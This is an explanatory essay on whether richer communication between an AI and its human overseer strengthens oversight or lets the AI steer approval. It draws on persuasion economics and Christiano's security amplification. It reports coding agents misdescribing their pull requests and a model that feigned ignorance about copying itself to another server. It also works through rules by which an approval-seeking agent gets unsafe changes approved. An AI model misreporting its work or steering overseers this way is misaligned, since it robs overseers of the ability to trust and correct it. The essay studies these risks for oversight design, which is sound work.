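# Does a Richer Channel Between an AI and Its Human Overseer Strengthen Oversight or Let the AI Steer the Overseer?

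## What bandwidth, oversight and manipulation mean here

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person, the overseer, judges what an AI system produces or does and can approve, correct or stop it. Oversight is meant to catch inaccurate outputs, malfunctions and violations of people's rights, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Overseers rely on the information they receive, which may be a score on a dashboard, a written explanation, a conversation with the system or a record of its reasoning. The bandwidth of the channel between the AI and the overseer is how much information can pass through it in a given time. More bandwidth can help the overseer notice errors. But the AI writes or selects much of the information, and a well-chosen message can lead the overseer to approve work that does not deserve it.

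### One code change, several channels

For example, a programmer might ask an AI coding agent to repair the login page of software she maintains. A coding agent uses a language model to read and edit a project's files, then submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the software only if a reviewer approves it. The programmer is the overseer here, and the agent could report to her in several ways.

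In the narrowest channel, the agent sends one word, either "safe" or "unsafe". A choice among *k* possible messages carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so this channel carries at most one bit. The overseer learns the verdict but not the reasons for it.

If the agent adds a two-sentence summary, the volume is still tiny and she can read it in seconds, but the number of possible messages is far larger, since thirty words can combine in more ways than anyone could list. The agent therefore has discretion over what the summary mentions. A ten-page explanation adds volume, and her reading speed limits how much of that she can use. If she has twenty minutes for the review, the explanation may take up all of them before she has looked at any code.

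In a conversation, the overseer can ask about something the explanation skipped, which gives her some control over what information she receives, and the agent can fit each answer to her last question. The medium can also change, from text to diagrams or speech, while the content stays the same. Brain–computer interfaces are the extreme case of a change in medium.

Test logs widen the channel differently. The project's own server runs the tests and records which ones failed, so the log is independent evidence, meaning information that the AI did not write and cannot alter. The summary, the explanation and the agent's side of the conversation are AI-written content, meaning anything the AI composed or selected. She may learn more from a short log than from the ten pages. "More bandwidth" can therefore mean more volume, more speed, more possible messages, another medium, more exchange or better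 access to independent evidence, and a gain in one need not bring any of the others.

AI-written content and independent evidence are not always clearly separate. If the agent also wrote the tests, the log accurately records the results, but the agent chose what to test. The agent's recorded reasoning, the text that a language model generates on the way to its answer, is also AI-written, though it can look like a direct view of how the model reached that answer. The changed code is AI-written too, and it is what the overseer is judging. She can at least see every changed line in the version-control system, including any that the summary leaves out.

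Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. An automatic score flagged 406 of them (1.7%) as clearly mismatched, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The 1.7% is a rough estimate, because on a hand-labelled sample of 600 the score found only 55% of the true mismatches and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The researchers also sorted by hand 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of these the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the rest. They may have noticed the mismatches, since they could compare the description with the code, or many flagged requests may simply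 have been unfinished. The second explanation fits the paper's advice to reviewers, which begins with checking that the change is not empty.

Reviewers report giving less weight to AI-written support. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough, 41.0% named tests of the risky behaviour for human-written changes, and 23.8% did for AI-written ones. The share who named their own reasoning through the critical cases was 28.5% for human-written changes and 55.2% for AI-written ones. Some wrote that the AI's tests and explanations also needed checking, and the paper recommends that review tools visibly separate generated claims from evidence that a human has validated. These findings are self-reported, and the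 respondents were not observed reviewing.

Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 26.6% mentioned scope, volume or overload. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no detectable effect, but greater complexity led the developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

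### What travels in each direction

The AI's messages to the overseer can inform or sway her, often in the same sentence. Information also flows the other way, because the agent learns something about the maintainer from every question, edit and approval. If she asks three times about security and never about speed, the agent can serve her well by putting the security-relevant facts first. It can also use that knowledge to reassure her about security, expecting her not to notice a slowdown.

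El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat what the AI learns from the user's replies as one reason why conversational AI poses a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to those replies in real time, and over a long exchange it can influence a person in steps too small to notice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, call the evidence mixed on how much personalisation adds to an AI's persuasiveness. Some studies find an effect of about 3 percentage points, while others find a small effect or none.

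Security researchers such as Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025, *Secure Human Oversight of AI*) treat the communication channel between an AI and its overseer as something an organisation has to protect.

### Persuasion, manipulation and over-reliance

Persuasion, the broadest of the terms, means changing a person's belief or choice through communication, by good means or bad. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish it from coercion, which relies on incentives a person cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm. Within persuasion, they distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits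 of exercise while also shaming the client's body.

Philosophers have struggled to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most attempts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

If manipulation bypasses reason, a natural sign of it is that it stays hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target notices. A looser version that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the counterexample that people accept testimony from a credible source without deliberating about it, which is hardly manipulation.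 This happens in oversight too, when a reviewer takes a trusted colleague's word.

Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Attention has a norm too, which people fall short of when they dwell on something that matters less to the choice at hand. An agent could lead its overseer to do this without writing a false sentence, by spending nine pages on an elegant repair and half a line on a loosened permission check. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are hard to explain as trickery, because their targets may believe nothing false.

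Pressure accounts begin from those cases, in which the manipulator makes refusing harder, but not so hard that it amounts to coercion. An agent that resubmitted a rejected change forty times would be pressuring a tired maintainer. Most philosophers who write about pressure hold only that some manipulation works this way.

For oversight, a workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by misleading a person or bypassing their judgement. Pressure counts when it extracts approval from someone who has stopped judging. Because the definition joins its criteria with "or", it doesn't explain what the cases have in common, and Klenk warns that it can inherit the false positives of each criterion. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the practical concern is that approval may no longer depend on the quality of the work.

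Over-reliance, which can occur without manipulation, means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong and the person would have done better alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a definition that lets experimenters count cases of over-reliance, in which the person's initial decision is right, the AI's advice is wrong, and the person switches. If the initial decision and the advice agree, the experimenter can infer nothing about reliance. Ordinary code review seldom provides an initial decision to compare with the advice, because the maintainer usually reads the agent's summary before forming her own view.

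Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information or one's own checking, and it is one route to over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of imperfect decision aids and found errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the aid did not flag, and errors of commission, where they act on its bad advice. Experts and novices both made these errors, as did teams and individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. The review predates language models, so newer experiments would have to show how far the finding applies to them. It still suggests caution about treating stated distrust as evidence of low reliance. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents gave AI-written changes less initial trust than human-written ones, but they may still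 rely on those changes in practice.

### A true but selective summary, and an accident

Suppose the agent's summary reads "Repairs the login fault; all tests pass." Both statements are true, but the agent left out that the change also doubles the time before an idle session expires. Has the agent manipulated the maintainer?

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a form of manipulation that contains no falsehood and may even lead to a true belief. He calls it rational manipulation and gives five conditions:

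1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader sincerely holds the claim to be true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of a true fact that the listener might count against it.
4. The persuader deliberately withholds the fact, out of concern that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the withholding.

If the agent left out the session change because the maintainer might reject a harmless repair over it, the conditions are met, insofar as an agent can be said to have aims. The agent has made part of her decision for her, which the working definition counts as bypassing her judgement, even if the repair is in fact harmless.

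Much selective presentation is not manipulation. Breakey allows a persuader who is short of space to lead with the points that seem most telling, but he adds that this excuse weakens as the communication gets longer. Greater bandwidth can therefore make an omission manipulative when it would have been acceptable in a shorter message. His fifth condition also exempts open advocates, because their listeners know to look elsewhere for the other side. This exemption matters for debate and consultancy, protocols in which an AI argues for an answer before a judge.

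An explanation can mislead even when nobody meant it to. For example, a tidy list of precautions can give the maintainer the impression that someone carried them out. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) coined the phrase in its title for such unanticipated harms from AI explanations, to distinguish them from "dark patterns", which designers create to trick people. An account of manipulation that requires an intention to trick would exclude these harms. One could drop the requirement, or keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many readers will probably dislike both answers. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) take a middle position. They say a system has "intent" if it reliably acts on an incentive to manipulate, and they make no claim about machine minds.

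Klenk proposes a test of indifference, under which influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the means. His example is automated A/B testing, in which software tries versions of a web page and keeps whichever performs best. The owner wants only sales, but the process may still settle on a deceptive page.

By this test, the same misleading list could be either an error or manipulation. If nothing in training favoured it, it is an error, though it may still lead to over-reliance. But if training kept that style of writing because people approved more often when they saw it, the message works by misleading and counts as manipulation, whatever anyone intended. Bengio and colleagues warn that current training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users in this way. The maintainer cannot tell which it is by reading the list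 more carefully, because the difference lies in the system's history.

### Two arguments

AI safety researchers speak of "high-bandwidth" and "low-bandwidth" oversight, and each has a simple argument behind it. The argument for widening the channel runs:

1. The AI has information about its work that the overseer lacks.
2. Some errors, and some misconduct, show only in that information.
3. Overseers cannot correct what they cannot see.
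4. So the more they see, the more they catch.

The coding agent has a record of which files it opened and which repairs it tried and abandoned, but the maintainer sees that record only if someone shows it to her. The report by Bengio and colleagues illustrates the second premise. Researchers instructed Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then wrote to it as its management and asked how a copy of it had come to be on another server. The model claimed not to know, but its recorded reasoning showed that it had decided to be vague and redirect their attention. An overseer who saw only the reply would have had little evidence of this. The third premise matches what Ditz and colleagues, following earlier work, call epistemic access: without enough knowledge of the system, overseers may fail to detect its failures. The step to the conclusion is open to doubt because it assumes that the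 overseer can absorb the extra material and that the material is accurate.

The argument for narrowing the channel starts from the reader's side:

1. Whatever the overseer takes in can change the decision.
2. A capable sender that gains from approval picks, out of the messages available, the one most likely to win it.
3. A wider channel offers more messages to pick from, and back-and-forth shows the sender which ones work.
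4. So a wider channel makes it easier to get bad work approved.

Let *p*(*m*) be the probability that the overseer approves a bad change after reading message *m*. If a narrow channel allows the set of messages *M*, and a wide one allows a larger set *M′* that contains *M*, then the highest value of *p* over *M′* is at least as high as the highest value over *M*. A sender seeking approval therefore does at least as well with the wide channel, provided that *p* stays the same. But an overseer who knows how much room the sender has could trust every message less, which would lower *p*. A sender that gains from accuracy would not choose messages to maximize *p*. The inequality also covers only messages that the AI chooses, which excludes a server log it cannot alter.

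## Economic models of a biased adviser with few or many messages

The argument for narrowing the channel does not settle how much an overseer would discount messages from an AI that gains from her approval. Economists have studied this problem for decades using models in which a sender holds or controls information and a receiver makes a decision. Here the sender is an AI whose payoff rises with approval, which may mean only that its training favoured whatever people approved. Bandwidth is the number of different messages the AI can send or, in one model, the number of bits per decision.

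### A decision-maker on her own

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another. Source A is at least as good as source B for every decision-maker, whatever her goals, exactly when B is a garbled version of A, meaning that someone with A's reports could imitate B's by adding noise. Silence is a garbled version of everything. So even a poor source cannot leave a rational decision-maker worse off, on average, than no source at all, because she can always ignore it. If *a* is her action, *u* her payoff and *s* the message, then

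E[ max over *a* of E(*u* | *s*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u*).

On the left she picks the best action for each message, and on the right she picks one action for all of them.

A test log from the project's own server comes close to this case. But the inequality assumes that the maintainer knows how often each message appears with good changes and with bad ones, that reading takes her no time or effort, and that she updates by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that neither the source nor the work under review changes because she is reading. An interested sender violates this last assumption because it chooses its messages based on how it expects her to react. If its channel widens, the sender can redesign the whole set of messages instead of just adding to it, and the new set may lack information that the old one had.

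### A rule that earns approval for bad changes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study how far a sender can move a rational receiver who knows what the sender is doing. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigations to run to persuade a judge. The numbers in that example also apply to code review.

Suppose 30% of a coding agent's changes are safe and the maintainer cannot tell which. Her payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so she approves a change when it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no advice, she rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. The agent's payoff is 1 for each approval, whether or not the change is safe. If it reported truthfully on every change, she would approve 30% of them.

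The adviser can do better than honesty by recommending approval for all the safe changes and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it recommends the 300 safe ones and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. A recommended change is then safe with probability exactly 0.5, so the overseer approves it. She approves 60% of the changes, twice as many as if the adviser were honest, and half of those she approves are unsafe. She is right about the 300 safe changes and the 400 unsafe ones she rejects, which is 70% of the total, the same as with no adviser.

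The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule. If the agent recommends a share *q* of unsafe changes, a recommended change is safe with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*), which is at least 0.5 only if *q* ≤ 3/7. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she approves. A slightly smaller *q* would remove the tie.) The only limit Bayes' rule puts on the agent is that her beliefs must average to the 30% she started with, which they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Because the agent openly rejects 400 bad changes, its recommendation of the other 600 is just credible enough for her to approve them. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a model is not for them.

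The channel in this example carries one bit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, so two messages are enough for a yes-or-no approval. A ten-page explanation would win the agent no more approvals from this overseer. This weakens the argument for narrowing the channel, because even the narrowest useful channel leaves the agent its full advantage.

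The model makes the strong assumption that the overseer knows the rule, including the 3/7, and that the agent cannot depart from it after seeing a particular change. Kamenica's (2019) review of later work is likewise limited to decision-makers who understand how the information arises. No contract binds a coding agent to a rule. But the same AI model handles thousands of changes, and a team that audited enough of its past recommendations could estimate how often it recommends bad ones, at least until the next version arrives. Dropping the assumption would not help the agent against a rational overseer. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit to a rule does at least as well as one in any other communication game with the same preferences, so the agent cannot do better than 60%.

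The overseer can lower that ceiling by being harder to satisfy. If a bad approval did her so much harm that she required a 0.9 chance of safety, the agent could win approval for at most 0.3 / 0.9, or a third, of its changes, and only a tenth of those would be unsafe. She does better still if she can commit to a policy in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who commits to the sender's least favourite action whenever she is less than certain can force full disclosure. That policy is hard to keep to, because she would want to approve a change that is 80% likely to be safe.

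### Adding a test the agent cannot touch

Suppose the maintainer also has an independent test that is right 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe changes alike, and the agent's rule stays the same. Of the 600 recommended changes, 270 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. A recommended change that passes is safe with probability 0.9, and one that fails is safe with probability 0.1. She approves the 300 that pass and rejects the rest. She is now right 94% of the time, against 90% with the test alone, even though the agent's recommendation by itself did not improve her decisions.

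An agent that knew about the test could redesign its rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their method to receivers who have evidence of their own. Applied here, the extension gives a new best rule for the agent, which is to recommend 75% of the safe changes but only one in 28 unsafe changes. Its recommendation then raises the chance that a change is safe to 0.9, which is high enough that she approves the change even if it fails the test. She decides on the remaining changes by the test. In total she approves 38.5% of changes, and she is right 90% of the time, the same as with the test alone.

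| What the overseer has | Changes approved | Unsafe share of approvals | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – | 70% |
| Agent's advice | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Test only | 34% | 21% | 90% |
| Test and advice, agent's rule unchanged | 30% | 10% | 94% |
| Test and advice, agent's rule redesigned | 38.5% | 24% | 90% |

So the agent can remove the benefit of its own advice, but not the benefit of the test. These figures hold only if the test's errors are independent of the agent's recommendations. If the agent wrote the tests and they passed every change it recommended, she would be back at 70%.

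### When listening does harm

A rational overseer who knows the rule the agent uses to choose its messages is never worse off, on average, for listening. She may be no better off, and half of what she approves may be unsafe, but ignoring the agent would not have improved her record. The messages can leave her worse off than silence only if she is mistaken about the rule, short of attention, or bad at updating her beliefs.

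Suppose she believes the agent recommends 3/7 of unsafe changes when it really recommends 6/7. She approves 900 changes out of 1,000, 600 of them unsafe, and is right 40% of the time, compared with 70% if she had no adviser.

The overseer can misdirect her attention even if she has no false beliefs about the agent. If reading its explanation takes all of her twenty minutes and she never opens the test results, she gets the 70% that the advice gives her instead of the 90% that the test would have given her. This loss comes from the message's length, whatever the message contains. A perfectly rational reader would have opened the test results first, but the agent's summary is usually at the top of the page.

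An overseer might update wrongly by forgetting that most changes are unsafe to begin with. If she started out treating safe and unsafe as equally likely, she would follow an agent that recommended 90% of the unsafe changes, because she would think each recommended change had a 53% chance of being safe. She would be right 37% of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the inference in the other direction: if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be the reason.

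Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that people often cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Reading more of an agent's messages is therefore a poor way to learn the rule it follows, and checking how its past recommendations turned out is a better way.

### Counting messages

Many decisions offer more than two options, such as which of several repairs to adopt. A sender with few messages then cannot recommend every action it might like to. Aybas and Turkel (2022), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, which they revised in June 2026, keep Kamenica and Gentzkow's model but allow the sender at most *k* messages. Let *V*(*k*) be the sender's best average payoff, with its worst possible payoff set to zero. For *k* of 2 or more, they prove that

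*V*(*k*+1) − *V*(*k*) ≤ 2/(*k*−1) × *V*(*k*).

With *k* = 2 messages, a third can raise the sender's payoff by at most 200%, which would triple it. The limit is 100% for a fourth message (*k* = 3) and 20% for a twelfth (*k* = 11).

The proof starts from the best rule with *k*+1 messages, arranges the messages in a ring and merges two neighbours into one vaguer message. There are *k*+1 ways to do this, and each original message is unchanged in *k*−1 of them. The merged rules therefore keep, on average, at least (*k*−1)/(*k*+1) of the original rule's payoff, and the best rule with *k* messages does at least as well as that average.

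The following example illustrates the first step. It comes from the family of cases that Aybas and Turkel use to show that the bound is tight. A login failure has four equally likely causes, each with its own repair. The maintainer adopts a repair only if she is at least 75% sure of the cause, and the agent gains whenever she adopts any repair. With two messages, the agent can name one cause or stay vague. It names that cause every time the cause is the true one and one-ninth of the time when it isn't. Hearing the cause named makes her exactly 75% sure, so she adopts the repair a third of the time. With three messages, the agent can name any of three causes. When the fourth is the true cause, it names one of those three at random, with equal probability. Each message again makes her 75% sure, so she always adopts a repair.

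The third message triples the agent's payoff. The maintainer gains nothing, because she is indifferent between adopting a repair and waiting when the repair has a 75% chance of being correct. Wrong repairs rise from one case in twelve to one in four, but correct repairs also triple, and by her own standards their benefit exactly offsets the harm of the wrong ones.

The shrinking percentages might suggest that wide channels are harmless once they are wide enough. They do not establish this, because small gains compound. The bound allows *V* to grow by a factor of (*k*+1)/(*k*−1) at each step, and multiplying these factors from 1,000 messages to 2,000 gives

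(2,000 × 1,999) / (1,000 × 999) ≈ 4.

Under this bound, doubling the number of messages could quadruple the sender's payoff, and adding one word to a summary can multiply the number of possible messages by thousands. The actual gain may be much smaller. In an example that Aybas and Turkel plot, going from two messages to four triples the payoff, while the bound allows a sixfold increase. Gains also stop once the sender has as many messages as there are states to distinguish or actions to recommend. The sender's gain therefore depends more on how many options the overseer has than on how long the AI's report is.

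The bound concerns only the sender's payoff. The 2022 version of the paper gives an example with three states and five actions, in which the receiver chooses how many messages to allow. She prefers two to three, and three to none. With three messages the sender can be vague about both of the states that lead to its favourite actions, but with two it has to be more definite about one of them. Neither set of messages is a garbled version of the other, so Blackwell's ranking does not apply. Aybas and Turkel thus show that a limit on messages can help a rational receiver, but not that it usually does. Choosing the right limit also takes some knowledge of what the sender wants.

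### Counting bits

A limit on bits works differently when an AI reports on many cases at once, because it can encode the cases jointly. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, study a firm that presents many projects to investors. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one earns the investors 1 and a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only when they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With no limit on communication, the firm can win approval for 4/7 (about 57%) of its projects.

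Now suppose the investors allow the firm only one binary message for every two projects. If the firm discusses only half its projects, it wins approval for 2/7 of them all. It does better by sending one message about each pair. It says "good" whenever both projects are good, one time in six when only one is, and never when both are bad. The investors are then 7/8 sure that each project in a recommended pair is good, and they approve a third of all projects. With larger bundles and the same number of messages per project, the share approaches 51.9%, which is about a tenth less than the firm wins with one message per project.

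The general result depends on the channel's capacity *C*, the number of bits it can carry reliably per use. With *n* cases and *k* uses of the channel, the sender can do no better than with a rule that reduces the receiver's uncertainty by *kC*/*n* bits per case. In large batches, it can get arbitrarily close to that limit. Noise affects the limit only by changing the capacity. When the channel flips a quarter of all messages, *C* falls from 1 bit to about 0.19, and a firm with one project and one message can't persuade anyone. A firm with many projects and as many messages as projects still wins approval for 29.8% of its projects, about half of what it gets with no limit on communication.

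The investors gain nothing from any of these restrictions, because at 7/8 they are indifferent about each project they approve, whether the channel is wide or narrow.

By the same measure, cutting bits in the code-review example can hinder an honest agent more than a biased one. Reporting truthfully on every change takes about 0.88 bits per change, the uncertainty in a 30% chance. The biased agent's rule, which recommends 3/7 of unsafe changes, takes only about 0.28. With a large batch and half a bit per change, the biased agent could follow its rule almost perfectly, while an honest agent could no longer report every verdict without error.

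### Cheap talk and checkable facts

In the models so far, the receiver knows the sender's rule. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk drops that assumption. The sender knows the facts, can say anything without penalty, and has not committed to a rule. In the code-review example, an agent that gains from every approval would recommend every change, so its recommendation would carry no information, and a rational maintainer would reject everything.

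Some communication survives when the two sides disagree less. Suppose the maintainer is choosing what share of users should get the new login page first. The best share could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and the agent always prefers ten percentage points more than is best for her. In Crawford and Sobel's standard version, where losses grow with the square of the error, the agent can credibly send only two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". She responds with 15% or 65%. The agent would be tempted to exaggerate any finer claim, so she would not believe it. If the agent's bias were one percentage point, it could credibly send up to seven messages. The size of the disagreement determines the number of useful messages here, and a wider channel does not change it. Noise in the channel may even raise welfare in cheap talk, according to a result cited by Le Treust and Tomala,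 but it does not in their own model, where the sender could have added the noise itself.

The outcome changes again when the facts can be checked. In the models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, the sender may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose an agent has a log showing between zero and three failed tests, and it can show the log or keep quiet. With zero failures it shows the log. The maintainer therefore reads silence as at least one failure, so an agent with one failure shows its log to avoid being taken for an agent with more. The same reasoning then leads an agent with two failures to show its log. Only an agent with three failures stays silent, so a sceptical maintainer can work out the number of failures in every case without any power to demand the log.

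This works only if she knows that the log exists and that the agent could easily show it. The maintainer whose agent left out the change to session expiry did not know there was anything to disclose, so she had no reason to infer anything from its silence. A two-sentence limit on summaries also weakens the inference, since the agent may have left something out only for lack of space, so in this setting allowing longer summaries helps the overseer.

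A sceptical overseer also cannot learn facts that nobody has gathered. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results still hold if the sender can hide its findings, as long as its claims are verifiable and the receiver knows which investigation it ran. The overseer can make the agent reveal its test results, but an agent that chooses the tests can still reach 60% approval.

### Why firms sometimes stop listening

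All these models take the quality of the work as given. Milgrom and John Roberts dropped that assumption in 1988 when they studied influence activities, the time and effort that employees spend trying to sway decisions in their own favour. Even if managers see through every exaggeration, employees who build a case for promotion have less time for their jobs. Managers cannot easily commit to ignoring what employees tell them, because they will want to use any useful information they receive. A firm can therefore gain by refusing to hear certain arguments, or by deciding by a fixed rule such as seniority. This makes most sense when the decision matters a great deal to the employees and little to the firm.

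A coding agent could face a similar trade-off between writing persuasive summaries and writing working code if its training rewarded both. The maintainer might judge each change as accurately as before and still have fewer good changes to approve. For routine changes, where a wrong choice between two acceptable repairs does little harm, her team could accept only the code and the server's test results, with no accompanying argument.

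## Proposals to limit how much the overseer reads

In the economic models, the overseer can be misinformed, but no message can make her stop caring about the task. Some AI safety researchers worry about messages that would do this, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument. Around 2018, several of them discussed limiting overseers to messages too simple to have this effect. They used "bandwidth" to mean the number of different messages an overseer might have to read.

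### Iterated amplification

The idea arose from iterated amplification, a training method that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed. Its purpose is to let people supervise an AI on tasks too large for any of them to judge alone. One round has four steps:

1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. AI assistants answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
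3. Developers train a new model to give, in one step, the answer that the person and the assistants reached together.
4. The new model takes over as the assistant, and the next round begins.

For example, the question "Is this code change safe?" might split into "Which files does it touch?", "Do any of them handle passwords?" and "Do the tests cover those files?" After one round, the model can answer the whole question at once, and the person can use the model to work on a larger question, such as whether the next release is ready. Training pushes the current model, *M*, towards the answers given by Amp(*M*), which is the person working with *M*.

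*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) suggests judging what the method could achieve by imagining an overseer who delegates to copies of herself. The AI learns from how she handles questions, not just from what she approves or rejects, so if a message corrupts her, the damage can spread to other copies and to later models.

### Keeping attacks out

Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Extra copies of an overseer protect against random lapses. If each copy independently goes wrong on one day in a million, two given copies both go wrong on one day in a trillion. But an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others too. Christiano uses the term security amplification for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its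 members.

His proposed solution gives each question a complexity score. Let *k*⁰ be the score below which questions are too simple to split further, and let *k*ᴬ be the score of the simplest attack on one person. The argument then runs:

1. *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ.
2. The group can split any question that scores *k*ᴬ or more into pieces that score less than *k*ᴬ.
3. No piece below *k*ᴬ contains an attack, so each member can safely read her piece.
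4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a person, and a group made of such groups is harder still to attack.

To define the score, Christiano imagines someone asking him to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't malicious. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that he picks question *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, a question he would pick one time in 1,000 scores about 10 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

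Half the time, his method draws a larger question and takes one of its subquestions. This lowers the score of subquestions that come up in many contexts. For example, "When did this happen?" helps answer both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose every larger question has 16 subquestions, and 64 equally likely larger questions share one of them. The shared subquestion is then at least 64 / (2 × 16) = 2 times as probable as any one of the 64, which makes it at least one bit simpler. If only 32 larger questions shared it, the calculation would guarantee no gain. So for a guaranteed gain, a subquestion has to leave out more than five bits of information about the larger question it came from.

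Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected a better one to replace it. Still, when he extends it from single questions to ways of producing them, it has the useful feature that the score depends on how hard the sender searched, and hardly at all on how long the message is. A ten-page explanation drawn at random from ordinary explanations scores close to zero, however improbable its exact wording. A sender that draws a million explanations and keeps the most persuasive adds at most about 20 bits, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20.

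As Christiano acknowledged, safe pieces can also combine into an unsafe whole. Suppose an overseer splits "What should I do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but together they can lead the system to pursue a rough guess at the user's values, even when the user tries to correct it. The complexity score would not have revealed this problem. Christiano later suggested asking what to do *given that* the values are only a best guess.

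### From 10⁸ to 10³⁰ questions

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where in between the danger would start. The two figures correspond to about 27 bits (log₂ 10⁸) and 100 bits (log₂ 10³⁰).

A search could test the lower threshold. Christiano estimated that one person who thinks up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to reach 10⁸. He expected to do much better by generating questions in bulk and testing only the suspicious ones, and he would have been surprised if the search found an attack. Nobody has measured either threshold, and no search of this kind could reach the upper one, which would take one person about 5 × 10²⁴ years.

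Saunders introduced the terms "high-bandwidth overseer" and "low-bandwidth overseer". A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of any input as she can in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer reads only inputs and answers to her subquestions that belong to a fixed, finite set. She can forward other material without looking at it. In code review, she might see only "Does line [A] change setting [B]?" and pass A and B to other copies of herself without reading them.

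To show how little she would read, Saunders converted Christiano's range into familiar inputs:

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 4 bits per pixel | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

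The figures for typical English probably overstate how many words fit in a given number of bits. They imply about 2.6 bits per word, but Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of roughly one bit per letter would allow only about half as many words. Even if the figures are right, a thirty-word summary of a code change falls in the range where Christiano was unsure.

The conversion also changes the meaning of the numbers. Christiano counted the random questions that someone draws before meeting an attack, while Saunders treats 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as sizes of the set of permitted inputs. The two counts are related, because at most 2*ᵏ* questions can score *k* bits or less. But a small set is safe only if its members are simple or someone has checked them. If a hostile sender compiled the set, even a set of two messages could include an attack.

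Saunders argues that, because the set of permitted inputs is finite, developers could record what the overseer does with each one and replace her with the resulting lookup table. So anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables consulting one another could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

A table is at least easier to check than a person. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) points out that observing a model's behaviour can verify a property only if someone tests every input. That is infeasible for a system that accepts any text. Testing a table with 10⁸ entries at 30 seconds each would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

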